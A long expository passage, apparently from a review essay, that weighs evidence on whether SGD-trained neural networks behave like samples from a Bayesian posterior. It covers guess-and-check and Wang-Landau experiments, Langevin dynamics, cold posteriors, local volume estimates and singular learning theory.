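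For larger training sets and more classes, the team used two other searches that don't use the gradient. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and Random Greedy Search looks for improvements near the best solution so far. Both generalized about as well as SGD. But neither samples the posterior, and the team acknowledges in its slides that these results don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

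### The scale of the initial weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced the similarity between guess-and-check and SGD to a poor choice of initial weights. They trained LeNets on 16 MNIST images, eight zeros and eight sevens, and collected 2,000 networks that fit them for each method. With weights drawn from [−1, 1], guess-and-check networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on test images and SGD networks 83.6%. Practitioners usually use Kaiming initialization, which scales the initial weights to the size of each layer. With this scaling, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess-and-check hardly changed.

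The larger weights stall SGD because they produce large outputs. If an output has the right sign and a magnitude of 20, the loss log(1 + exp(−20)) has a slope of about two billionths, so there is almost no gradient. SGD effectively stops soon after it first fits the data, while the decision boundary is still close to some of the training images. Smaller weights produce smaller outputs, so training continues to move the boundary away from those images.

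This experiment tests the claim that SGD samples the posterior. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change the labels it assigns. Rescaling the initial weights therefore leaves the posterior over functions unchanged, but it raised SGD's accuracy by almost 13 percentage points, so SGD can't match that posterior at both scales.

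How much of SGD's performance the posterior explains depends on whether we compare accuracy above chance or number of errors. Chance accuracy is 50%, which guess-and-check beats by 33 percentage points and SGD by 46. But guess-and-check makes between four and five times as many errors as SGD.

Longer training doesn't seem to account for the whole difference in accuracy, though a defender of the claim could point to it. Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data, whereas under the definition of P_SGD, training stops at the first perfect fit. The stalled runs are closer to that definition, and their average accuracy matched the posterior's. But after a single pass, properly initialized SGD networks were already more accurate than guess-and-check networks with similar normalized losses.

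Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already made no training errors, but their loss was above zero, so SGD could still change them. Their mean test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. A procedure that preserved the posterior would have left mean accuracy unchanged.

### Width and depth

Chiang and colleagues also reported that guess-and-check improves in wider networks. Peleg and Hein argue that this depends on how one normalizes the loss. When they instead divided each network's output by an estimate of how steeply it changes with the input, wider networks did worse than narrower ones with similar losses. They therefore based their conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalization.

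They varied the width of LeNet from 269 to 43,746 parameters on MNIST, and repeated the experiment with fully connected networks and small ResNets. SGD did better in wider networks in every case. Guess-and-check stayed about the same, apart from a slight improvement for the narrower LeNets on CIFAR10. The probability P(S) that a random network fits the training images also hardly changed with width. If neither P(S) nor the accuracy of the posterior changes, the prior can't explain why SGD does better in wide networks.

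Good solutions exist even for narrow networks. When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest LeNet on 400 images, SGD found weights that generalized well. Those weights would also have fitted a smaller training set, but SGD doesn't find them when given only the smaller set.

When Peleg and Hein added layers, by contrast, guess-and-check always got worse, and SGD got worse or stayed the same. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training images by chance. Peleg and Hein attribute the decline in performance to the architecture, since both methods followed a similar trend, but they don't claim that depth is harmful when there is plenty of data. They found the same trends in width and depth with 128 images on the easy task of telling zeros from sevens.

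These trends do not always hold for random fitting networks. In the matrix problem that Alexander and colleagues study, guess-and-check gets worse with width and better with depth.

### Estimating volumes with a random walk

Larger training sets require a method that doesn't rely on finding a fitting network by chance. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. Physicists call such a count a density of states. If all settings are equally likely beforehand, the values of g for networks with no training errors are proportional to how often guess-and-check would return each test score.

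We can't find g by trying every setting of the weights. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a single neuron with 100 weights, each +1 or −1. The neuron has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, and checking them all at one per nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years.

Wang and Landau published a way around this in 2001. Their algorithm walks at random through weight space and steers away from combinations of A and Q that it has already visited often. It starts with the guess that log g is zero everywhere and with an increment of 1, and then repeats these steps:

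1. Propose a small change, such as flipping the signs of a few weights, and calculate the new training and test scores.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old scores)/g(new scores), using the current estimates, or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Add the increment to log g for the scores at which the walk now stands, whether or not it moved, and count one visit there.
4. When all combinations of scores have had roughly equal numbers of visits, halve the increment and reset the counts. Stop when the increment is tiny.

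Suppose 1,000 settings give scores X and only one gives scores Y. An ordinary random walk would spend about a thousandth of its time at Y. With the correct g, the algorithm accepts every proposed move from X to Y but only one in a thousand from Y to X, so it spends equal time at both. If the estimate for Y is too low, the walk visits Y too often, and each visit raises the estimate. The visits even out only when the estimated ratios are about right.

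The algorithm needs only the ratios between the values of g, and those ratios are enough to compare accurate fitting networks with inaccurate ones. Mele and colleagues used it to count only training errors, so their study doesn't address generalization.

### High-volume networks that beat SGD

In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Ge Zhang (2022) applied the method to a toy problem in which a network with three or four small hidden layers learns the colours of points on two intertwined spirals from 40 examples. He compared trained networks with typical networks among all those with the same training loss, where "typical" means weighted by volume. The typical networks classified 83% to 87% of new points correctly, while the trained networks classified only 71% to 78% correctly.

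Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this to larger problems in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025; journal version 2026). "Entropy" here is the logarithm of volume. They treated each weight as the coordinate of an atom and the training loss as the energy of a molecule, which let them move all the weights at once with methods from molecular simulation. They kept the weights within a bounded range, since the volume would otherwise be infinite. They tuned the learning rate and batch size of SGD before the comparison.

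On MNIST they trained a convolutional network with only 362 weights on 250 images from all ten classes. At a training loss of about 0.04, the highest-volume networks had a test accuracy of 76%, against 68% for SGD. The high-volume networks also did better at three other tasks:

- telling the two colours of the spiral apart
- predicting house prices from 730 examples, with 6,661 weights
- telling deer from frogs in CIFAR10 after 2,500 training images, with a ten-layer network of 43,604 weights

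The team predicted an electronic property of polymers using a language model in which only the last part could vary. The high-volume networks did about as well as SGD or slightly better.

An independent check supports the MNIST figure. Yang and colleagues simulated the network as an ordinary molecular system at low temperature, without the Wang-Landau steering. Its test accuracy slowly climbed towards 76%. Accuracy climbed even when they counted only moments with a training loss between 0.04 and 0.041, so the improvement didn't come just from a better fit.

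The typical network's advantage over a trained one was smaller in wider networks. On a version of the spiral task with 250 training points and a continuous target, it shrank as the width rose from 30 to 1,000 neurons per layer, and at 1,000 the two did about equally well. This comparison used networks trained with Adam, because SGD did much worse. On the house price task, the advantage had almost disappeared at a width of 100.

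### From 30 images to 600

Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 images in their main experiments, and suspected that training set size explained the disagreement. To test this, they ran the Wang-Landau algorithm on ten-class MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 30, 300 and 600 training images. They used a base network with 75,958 weights, a deeper one with an extra convolutional layer, and a wider one with 151,862 weights. Every weight was +1 or −1.

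To save time, they split the range of test accuracies into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each, and let neighbouring walks swap networks. They also limited the search to networks with at most five training errors and to a ten-point range of test accuracies around the peak in estimated volume. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours. The estimated volume fell so steeply on either side of the peak that a random fitting network would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to it.

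The gradient-trained networks were trained with BinaryConnect, a method designed for binary weights. The table shows the advantage of full-batch gradient descent over fitting networks found by random search, in percentage points of test accuracy. The last two columns, calculated from the same results, show the error rate of the random networks divided by that of gradient descent.

| Data and network | Gap, 30 images | Gap, 300 images | Gap, 600 images | Error ratio, 30 images | Error ratio, 600 images |
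|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The gap in points more than halved in every row between 30 and 600 images, but most of the fall happened before 300 images. If we also count the runs with small batches, the gap grew between 300 and 600 images in four of twelve comparisons. Some of this may be noise, because the accuracy of the trained networks often varied by several points between runs. Gradient training was ahead in all 36 comparisons.

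A shrinking gap in percentage points is also weaker evidence than it looks, since any two methods that improve towards 100% must end up close together. The ratio of their error rates doesn't have this problem. By this measure, random networks caught up on Fashion-MNIST too, but fell further behind on MNIST. In all six rows, gradient descent was more accurate with 300 images than random sampling was with 600.

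### Does training-set size reconcile the studies?

Pakman and colleagues argue that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias takes over as the training set grows. They associate Peleg and Hein's work with small training sets and Yang and colleagues' work with large ones.

I don't think training-set size explains the conflicting results, because high-volume networks won on several small training sets. The spiral task had 40 points, hardly more than the 32 images Peleg and Hein used. The MNIST results are even harder to reconcile with this explanation. Yang and colleagues found typical networks 8 points ahead of SGD with 250 images, while Pakman and colleagues found gradient training between 6 and 17 points ahead with 300. A difference of 50 images can't explain this reversal.

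Network size is a more promising explanation. One MNIST network had 362 weights and the others had at least 75,958. Yang and colleagues found that the advantage of high-volume networks shrinks with width, and Peleg and Hein found that SGD improves with width while guess-and-check barely changes. Together, these results suggest that SGD is a poor optimizer in very narrow networks, where it does worse than the typical solution, and that this gap shrinks as the network widens. This would explain the direction of most of the results, but nobody has tested it by varying width and training-set size together while holding everything else fixed.

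The studies also examine different sets of networks. Guess-and-check accepts every network without training errors, including those that only just get the labels right. Yang and colleagues fixed a low training loss and limited the size of the weights, so a network couldn't reach that loss just by scaling its weights up. This excludes many networks that barely fit. Chiang and colleagues found that, even among perfect fits, networks with lower normalized loss tend to have better test accuracy. The high-volume networks of Yang and colleagues are therefore probably more accurate than draws from P_B, and their success is weaker evidence about P_B than it first appears.

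Across the studies, randomly sampled networks that fit the training data generalize far better than chance, so the prior is clearly informative about images. This does not show that SGD samples networks in proportion to the prior, and SGD does not do so for properly initialized networks trained on few images.

### Continuous weights and larger training sets

Pakman and colleagues caution that binary weights differ from the continuous weights of ordinary networks, and one difference could be very important. Buzaglo and colleagues argue that simple functions are probable because surplus neurons can drop out through weights of zero, but weights restricted to +1 or −1 are never zero. Continuous weights can come close to zero, and Madhow and Wang have extended the argument to them. A continuous prior might therefore favour simple functions more strongly. But the restriction to two values probably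 makes gradient training harder too, so we can't predict which method would benefit more from continuous weights.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) provides some evidence about larger training sets. They measured the volume around individual trained networks, rather than the total volume of all networks with a given accuracy. They moved each network's weights in 500 random directions, recorded how far they could go before the training loss exceeded a threshold, and converted the distances into a volume. Because each weight adds a dimension, small differences in distance change the volume enormously. With 10,000 weights, going 1% further in every direction multiplies the volume by about 10⁴³.

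Fan and colleagues trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and CIFAR10 and measured the volume of each network's minimum on the loss surface of a small training set. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits a subset of 600, and it generalizes much better than one trained on the 600 alone. But its minimum had a much smaller volume on that surface, which would explain why training on 600 images never finds it. As they added data to the small training set, nearly all the volumes shrank, and those of the less accurate networks shrank faster.

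We should expect this from Bayes' rule. Suppose that, before training, functions with a 20% error rate are together 10²⁰ times as probable as functions with no errors. Each new example rules out about a fifth of the remaining inaccurate functions, so the two groups are equally probable after about 206 examples. More data can therefore make accurate networks typical even if they were extremely rare at the start.

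The pattern sometimes failed on two other tasks, classifying points on a rolled-up surface and arithmetic with remainders, where training ended at networks with smaller volumes than those trained on more data. Fan and colleagues note that many small regions could together have more total volume than one large region. Their measurements therefore support a preference for large volumes but can't establish that SGD samples in proportion to volume.

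Mingard and colleagues used far more data than the random searches did. In their comparison, gradient training no longer had an advantage, and the posterior was slightly more accurate than SGD. However, they took the posterior from the infinite-width limit and stopped training at the first perfect fit. Peleg and Hein found that width barely affects guess-and-check, which is some reason to trust the limit for networks like theirs, but they could check this only on tiny training sets. A decisive experiment would estimate the posterior of a finite network with continuous weights on thousands of images, and compare it with properly initialized SGD both at the first perfect fit and after long training.

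## Gradient noise and long-run samplers: when the dynamics sample a posterior

We can work out which distribution a training rule produces, rather than comparing trained networks with posterior draws. The distribution is the Bayesian posterior in at least two cases, when a linear model starts from suitable random weights and when gradient descent has the right amount of added noise. Ordinary SGD on a deep network meets neither set of conditions.

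### Posterior samples from a random start

A model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ starts with its two weights drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Its only training example has input (1, 1) and label 2, so the weights must add up to 2 to fit it. Gradient descent on the squared error changes both weights by the same amount on this example, so if they start at 0.6 and −1, they end at 1.8 and 0.2. The difference between them stays at 1.6.

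Conditioning on the sum with Bayes' rule also leaves the distribution of the difference unchanged, because the sum and difference of two independent normal variables with equal variance are independent. In the posterior, the sum is 2 and the difference has the distribution it had before training. Gradient descent from a random start produces exactly this posterior, although its steps are deterministic. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Matthews and co-workers that this holds for linear regression in general if the initial weights are Gaussian.

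However, the step sizes have to suit the prior. If w₁ had variance 4 instead of 1, its posterior mean would be 1.6, but gradient descent would still give it a mean of 1. Making the steps for w₁ four times as large as those for w₂ would make gradient descent match the posterior again.

Noisy labels require a different loss. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) describes a method from 2010 that draws random weights from the prior and random noise for the labels. The method then minimizes the error in fitting that noise plus a penalty for moving away from the drawn weights. Adding the posterior mean to the minimizer gives an exact posterior sample.

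A deep network is also a linear model if we freeze every layer except the last. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) show in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, in the infinite-width limit, training only the last layer on squared error gives an exact draw from the Gaussian process posterior. Training all the layers gives a different distribution.

We can see the difference with two images at an angle of 60° and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Before training, the outputs for the two images each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.609. Suppose training moves the output on the first image from its random initial value f₀(x) to the label y. The output on the second image, x′, then ends at

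f(x′) = f₀(x′) + r · (y − f₀(x)),

where r measures how much a training step that raises the first output also raises the second. If only the last layer moves, r equals the correlation, 0.609, and the formula is the usual rule for conditioning a normal distribution. If both layers move, r comes from the neural tangent kernel and is 0.471 under the standard scaling. With y = 1, the second output is positive in 78% of runs in the first case and 72% in the second.

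Lee and colleagues conclude that fully training an infinitely wide network does not sample the posterior of any probabilistic model. A possible exception is a linear network without biases, for which the two values of r agree. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) proposes a modified training method whose results follow a posterior in this limit, but its prior comes from the tangent kernel rather than the usual random network. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) extends the correspondence to noisy labels by showing that penalizing the weights has the same effect on the posterior mean as assuming noise.

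So even in the limit where the mathematics is simplest, P_SGD ≈ P_B is an approximation. How well it holds for ordinary networks is a separate question, because each weight hardly moves during training in this limit. Lee and colleagues found, in tests on 128 MNIST images, that the relative change in the first and last layers shrank as 1/√width. In the 2021 function counts, networks of width 1,024 matched the random-network posterior better than they matched the tangent-kernel theory.

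### Adding the right noise

Langevin dynamics, named after the physicist Paul Langevin, takes the randomness from the steps instead of the starting point. Define U(w) as minus the logarithm of the likelihood times the prior, so that the posterior density is proportional to e^(−U). Each step moves downhill on U and adds Gaussian noise:

w ← w − η ∇U(w) + √(2ηT) ξ

Here ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and T is the temperature. Now picture a large population of networks that all follow this rule, with density p(w). The downhill steps carry probability at the rate −p∇U. The noise spreads it from crowded regions to empty ones at the rate −T∇p. The two flows cancel everywhere if

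p∇U + T∇p = 0, or equivalently ∇ ln p = −∇U/T,

which means that p is proportional to e^(−U/T). At T = 1 this is the posterior. If U keeps the weights from drifting off to infinity, the population settles into this distribution from any start.

The result is exact only for infinitely small steps. If U = aw²/2 for a single weight, the variance after many steps is T/[a(1 − ηa/2)] instead of the correct T/a, which is about 5% too large when ηa = 0.1. Samplers can remove this error with a Metropolis correction, which accepts or rejects each move with a suitable probability.

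The prior in the long-run distribution need not match the distribution of the initial weights, because the long-run distribution doesn't depend on where training started. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) relates this prior to weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at every step. With decay strength γ and temperature T, the prior is Gaussian with variance T/γ. It matches the initial distribution only for suitable choices of γ and T.

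*Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues, 2026) shows that with too little weight decay, the posterior can concentrate on networks that output only zero. A ReLU network is dead in this way if the weights in one hidden layer are so negative that all its neurons output zero. The share of random networks that are dead stays the same however widely the weights are spread, but the outputs of all other networks grow with the spread, and so does their squared error. As the prior widens, the posterior probability of the dead networks therefore approaches one.

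Portilheiro and colleagues call this "heat death" and observed it in 512 simulated runs of a small network with three hidden layers. Without decay, the share of dead networks kept rising, and the average loss rose with it. Their theorem requires the loss to grow without limit as any nonzero function is scaled up. Squared error has this property, but the usual classification loss does not, because scaling up a function that gets every label right brings the loss closer to zero. At least for regression, running a sampler longer can make the network worse while bringing the distribution closer to equilibrium.

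### What the noise in SGD does instead

SGD's small batches also add noise to the gradient steps. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derive the resulting distribution near a minimum. They assume roughly constant Gaussian noise, small steps, and an average loss L that is quadratic in the region where the weights move.

Consider one direction in weight space with curvature a, where the gradients of single examples have variance c. With step size η and batches of B examples, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa and adds noise of variance η²c/B. The variance of the weight settles where the two effects balance, at about

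ηc / (2aB).

The ratio η/B therefore acts as a temperature. Doubling the step size and the batch size together leaves the variance unchanged.

With n training examples and a nearly flat prior, the posterior is proportional to e^(−nL) and has variance 1/(na) in the same direction. The two variances agree if η = 2B/(nc). But all directions share one step size, so the variances agree in every direction only if the noise is isotropic, meaning that c is the same in every direction.

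In practice, gradient noise is stronger in steeper directions. Suppose one direction has curvature 100 and another has curvature 1, with gradient noise variance in the same proportion. The posterior is then ten times as wide in the flat direction as in the steep one, but SGD spreads equally far in both. Mandt and colleagues choose the step size that brings the SGD distribution as close as possible to the posterior in KL divergence. With that step size, the SGD variance in this example would still be about twice the posterior variance in the steep direction and one-fiftieth of it in the flat one.

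Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured the noise in convolutional and fully connected networks trained on MNIST and on two collections of small colour photographs. The noise occupied only 0.3% to 2% of the available dimensions. They prove, under assumptions about SGD's long-run behaviour, that it settles into a distribution proportional to e^(−Φ/T). The function Φ equals the training loss only if the noise is isotropic (the same in every direction), which the measured noise is not. The corresponding prior is uniform over the allowed weights, so the initial distribution has no role here either.

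Chaudhari and Soatto's theory also predicts that the weights of individual networks keep moving in loops even when the distribution over weights stays constant. To test this, they trained a small network on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 passes through the data. After discarding the first 1,000 passes, they found slow periodic components in the movement of the weights, and correlations over very long times. Pure Brownian motion, the random walk behind Langevin dynamics, would not produce either.

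SGD also differs from Langevin dynamics when a network fits its data perfectly. If the squared error is zero on every example, each example's gradient is zero too, so the noise vanishes and SGD stops, whereas Langevin dynamics would keep exploring the set of perfect fits.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, make a looser claim, that noise drives SGD towards minima that hold a large share of the posterior. They approximate this share by

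e^(−C) · ∏ √(λ/λᵢ),

where C is the loss at the minimum plus the weight-decay penalty, λᵢ is the curvature in direction i and λ is the curvature that the prior contributes. A direction 100 times as curved as the prior reduces the share by a factor of ten. More noise should favour broad minima, and less noise should favour deep ones, so some intermediate level should generalize best.

They tested this on a network with 800 hidden neurons, at first with 1,000 MNIST images. In the theory, the noise scale is about ηn/B, so the best batch size B should be proportional to both the step size η and the number of training examples n. It was proportional to the step size over two orders of magnitude, and to the number of examples above about 20,000. This is good evidence that ηn/B controls the noise, but weak evidence for posterior sampling, because any theory in which generalization depends on the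 amount of noise would predict the same scaling.

### Why the walk takes too long

Even with ideal noise, the time a network takes to cross a barrier between minima typically grows exponentially with the barrier's height. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples and the average loss at the top of the barrier is 0.01 higher than at the minimum. U is then 500 higher, and at T = 1 the crossing takes on the order of e^500, or about 10²¹⁷, steps. Networks have many ways around such barriers, so this is not an estimate for a real network, but it shows why a sampler may never visit all the important regions.

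Measurements in *Almost Bayesian* suggest that late in training, SGD often moves even more slowly than a standard random walk, which needs four times as long to go twice as far. The paper attributes this to regions with many good solutions, which trap the weights, so its tempered posterior covers only the places that SGD can reach. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that they assume an approximate steady state and that the theory does not fully cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

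In the function counts used to test the claim that P_SGD ≈ P_B, training usually stopped at the first perfect fit, long before such slow mixing could have brought the networks to equilibrium. If the function frequencies match the posterior, the match must therefore come mainly from the random initialization and the path training takes from it, as it does for the linear model. The claim can hold even though SGD is a poor Langevin sampler, but the Langevin theorem doesn't support it.

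### Cold posteriors

Long runs of better samplers let us test how good the posterior itself is. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posterior of networks such as ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR10. Predictions averaged over the samples were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. The averaged predictions improved significantly when the team sampled from the posterior density raised to the power 1/T, with the temperature T far below 1. At T = 0.1, a setting of the weights that was twice as probable as another becomes 1,024 times as probable.

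This "cold posterior effect" is a problem for the claim about SGD. Averaging the predicted probabilities of many networks can't give a higher cross-entropy loss than those networks have on average. So if the posterior average has a higher loss than SGD, a typical single draw must too, and a network trained by SGD can't be a typical draw.

The conclusion holds only if the sampler worked. *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, pointed out that the team had used Langevin dynamics without the Metropolis correction, so the poor predictions might be due to the sampler rather than the posterior.

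Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, repeated the test with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is more accurate but takes far more computation. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on the surface U, pushes the ball in a random direction and follows its frictionless path for a while. A Metropolis step then corrects for numerical error. The gradients come from the whole training set, so there is no batch noise. The team did not need a cold posterior to get near-optimal predictions, and cooling sometimes made the predictions worse.

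They attribute most of the effect to data augmentation, which is training on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of the images. With augmentation, the loss no longer corresponds to the likelihood of a fixed set of labels, so it is unclear which distribution counts as the posterior at T = 1.

To check whether this sampler covered the posterior, the team compared several independent runs using a statistic that is close to 1 when runs agree. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR10 and 98% on a set of film reviews. For some individual weights it was very large, so the runs were exploring different parts of weight space. They may have spent too little time in the largest regions, which would bias the results against simple functions. But some differences in weights are harmless, since swapping two hidden neurons changes the weights without changing the function.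 Agreement in predictions is the more relevant test, though all the runs could still have missed the same region.

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) offer another explanation for why cooling helps. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, they argue that standard Bayesian networks assume far too much label noise. The labels of MNIST and CIFAR10 have been checked carefully, so labelling an image a second time would tell us little. Cooling the posterior gives each label more weight. For Gaussian process regression, they show that the posterior at any positive temperature is equivalent to an ordinary posterior with a different prior. Wilson and Izmailov likewise find it neither surprising nor discouraging that cooling helps.

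A later study, cited in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024), attributes the cold posterior effect to underfitting and argues that cold posteriors are fully Bayesian.

P_B, as defined at the start, assumes no label noise. Its likelihood is either 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing. Cooling also narrows a Gaussian prior over the weights, but in a ReLU network without biases, P_B doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, so it is the same at every temperature. The cold posterior effect shows that a posterior that assumes noisy labels can predict badly, which is much less damaging to the claim about SGD than it first appears.

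### What a finite network's posterior contains

Long-run sampling also bears on the objection that SGD learns features whereas the infinite-width posterior does not.

Göring and colleagues used Langevin dynamics to train two-layer ReLU networks with 512 hidden neurons on sparse parity. In this task, each input is +1 or −1, the label is the product of a few of the inputs, and the network has to discover which ones. No neurons responded to the target with 100 training examples, but a few had aligned with it strongly with 1,000, while most still didn't respond. These neurons aligned abruptly at a critical number of examples. The error then fell quickly, whereas the infinite-width theory predicts only a slow, smooth improvement.

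Their explanation is that neurons with a slight initial advantage receive larger updates and reduce the remaining error, which leaves less for the others to learn. A theory that treats all neurons alike predicted roughly when the change would occur but greatly underestimated the improvement. When they extended the theory to include learning which inputs should have large weights, it matched the measured errors.

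If these runs came close to equilibrium, feature learning is a property of the finite network's posterior and not evidence against Bayesian sampling. The result also means that the infinite-width posterior can be a poor substitute for the finite one on tasks where learning features helps, which limits what we can learn about those tasks from the function counts.

### One draw or an average

The claim that P_SGD ≈ P_B compares a trained network with a single draw from the posterior. The full Bayesian prediction averages over all draws and is usually better. Suppose that on each of ten images, 60% of the posterior draws give the right label. A single draw gets four of the ten wrong on average, while a majority vote over many draws gets all ten right. The claim therefore implies only that one trained network should be as good as one draw, not that it should be as good as the full Bayesian prediction.

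A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks that share an architecture but are trained from different initializations. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* describes this as an approximate average over the posterior, using several good points instead of one. If each run were an exact posterior draw, the average would approach the Bayesian prediction as the ensemble grew.

The wide-network theory shows that this can fail however many networks we train. In the example with two images, the average output on the second image is 0.471 for fully trained networks and 0.609 under the posterior. Training more networks makes the estimate of 0.471 more precise but doesn't move it towards 0.609.

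Izmailov and colleagues found that, for finite networks, deep ensembles matched the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo about as closely as a standard Langevin sampler did, though clear differences remained. So an ensemble of ordinary training runs can approximate the posterior average about as well as a method designed to sample the posterior. We can learn little from this about single functions, because an average keeps only the probability of each label on each image and loses the information about which labels occur together.

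### The volume around a trained network

Since nobody can run a sampler to equilibrium on a large network, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* measures the prior directly. Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and estimate its local volume, which is the probability that random initial weights would land in the surrounding region where the network behaves almost the same. They count a network as behaving almost the same if the average KL divergence between its predictions and the trained network's is below a small cutoff, usually 0.01.

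To estimate the volume, they measure distances in random directions, as Fan and colleagues did, but stop where the divergence reaches the cutoff. If r is the distance in one direction and n the number of weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. For a Gaussian prior, they also weight each point by its probability. The estimate is correct on average, but almost every sample is far too small, because rare directions contribute nearly all of the volume.

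This bias can be very large when the region is elongated. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 10,000 dimensions that extends 10 units along half of its axes and 1 unit along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball with radius √10, or about 3.16. But a random direction mixes long and short axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the boundary, so nearly every measurement gives about 1.41. The estimated volume is then too small by a factor of (3.16/1.41)^10,000, which is more than 3,500 orders of magnitude. The volumes that Fan and colleagues estimated could have the same bias.

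Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for that bias. They guess which directions are flat from Adam's running average of squared gradients for each weight. The chance of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻ᵐ, so the highest estimate is the most trustworthy, although they can't say how close it is to the truth.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated volume is one part in 10^(3.6×10⁸). That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. Weights are ordinarily stored in 32 bits or fewer, so this figure suggests that either the method still underestimates the volume considerably or many trained weights lie far out in the tails of the initial distribution.

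The figure also doesn't measure P(f), because the same function occurs in other parts of weight space. A layer of 1,000 neurons can be reordered in about 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways without changing the function, though even that factor is tiny on this scale.

Comparing the local volumes of networks is more informative than a single estimate. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR10, and "poisoned" a second copy by also rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of images. The poisoned network had a low training loss but generalized worse. Its local volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training, but fell below it at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's errors on new images began to diverge, and was smaller at the end of training. The difference in volume was visible even on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

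This fits the idea that functions which generalize badly take up less of weight space. It doesn't show that training samples networks in proportion to volume, because the poisoning forced the second network into its small region.

Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training samples the exact posterior because, near a minimum, gradient descent narrows the distribution over parameters much faster in steep directions than in flat ones. Isotropic noise would correct this only after an unrealistically long time. They find it more plausible that random initialization gives each basin the right total probability, even if the distribution within each basin is wrong.

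The claim needs careful wording. If a basin contains every starting point from which training leads to a given set of solutions, then noise-free gradient descent reaches those solutions with exactly the basin's prior probability, by definition. The claim has content only if it concerns the volume of the solutions themselves. Scherlis and Belrose give such a version for two regions A and B that both have low training loss:

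ln [P(A)/P(B)] = ln [V(A)/V(B)] + ln [D(A)/D(B)]

P is the probability that training ends in a region, V is the region's volume under the initial distribution, and D is the average factor by which training raises the density there. Exact posterior sampling would make the last term zero for regions with equal loss. The weaker claim is that this term stays smaller than the volume term.

Even the weaker claim could fail. Training regularly ends up in regions as improbable as the one around Pythia 31M, so it must raise the density there by enormous factors. A small relative difference between two such factors could outweigh a large difference in volume. Scherlis and Belrose suggest testing the claim directly by measuring the volume of initial weights from which training leads to a given behaviour.

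## Training over time: sudden, delayed and order-dependent learning

Some networks make no visible progress on new inputs for thousands of training steps and then learn a rule quickly. A Bayesian posterior can change just as abruptly, but only when the data change, and it does not depend on the order of the examples. We can therefore check the Bayesian account against the course of training as well as its result.

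### How more data can make the posterior jump

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how the posterior over weights changes as the training set grows. The theory uses a smooth likelihood, so a network that makes a mistake on the training data becomes less probable, whereas under P_B it has zero probability.

Consider the region of weight space around one solution, and let L be that solution's average loss on n examples. Weights whose average loss is higher by ε have a likelihood that is lower by a factor of e^(nε), so only weights within about 1/n of the best loss contribute much. For small ε, the prior probability of the weights within ε of the best loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The region's total contribution to the posterior is therefore roughly e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this is the free energy,

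F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

up to a constant and smaller terms. The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely a solution's weights must be set to keep the loss near its minimum. If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Networks usually have a lower λ because many changes to their weights leave the function unchanged. For example, if only the sum of two weights matters, λ is 1/2 rather than 1.

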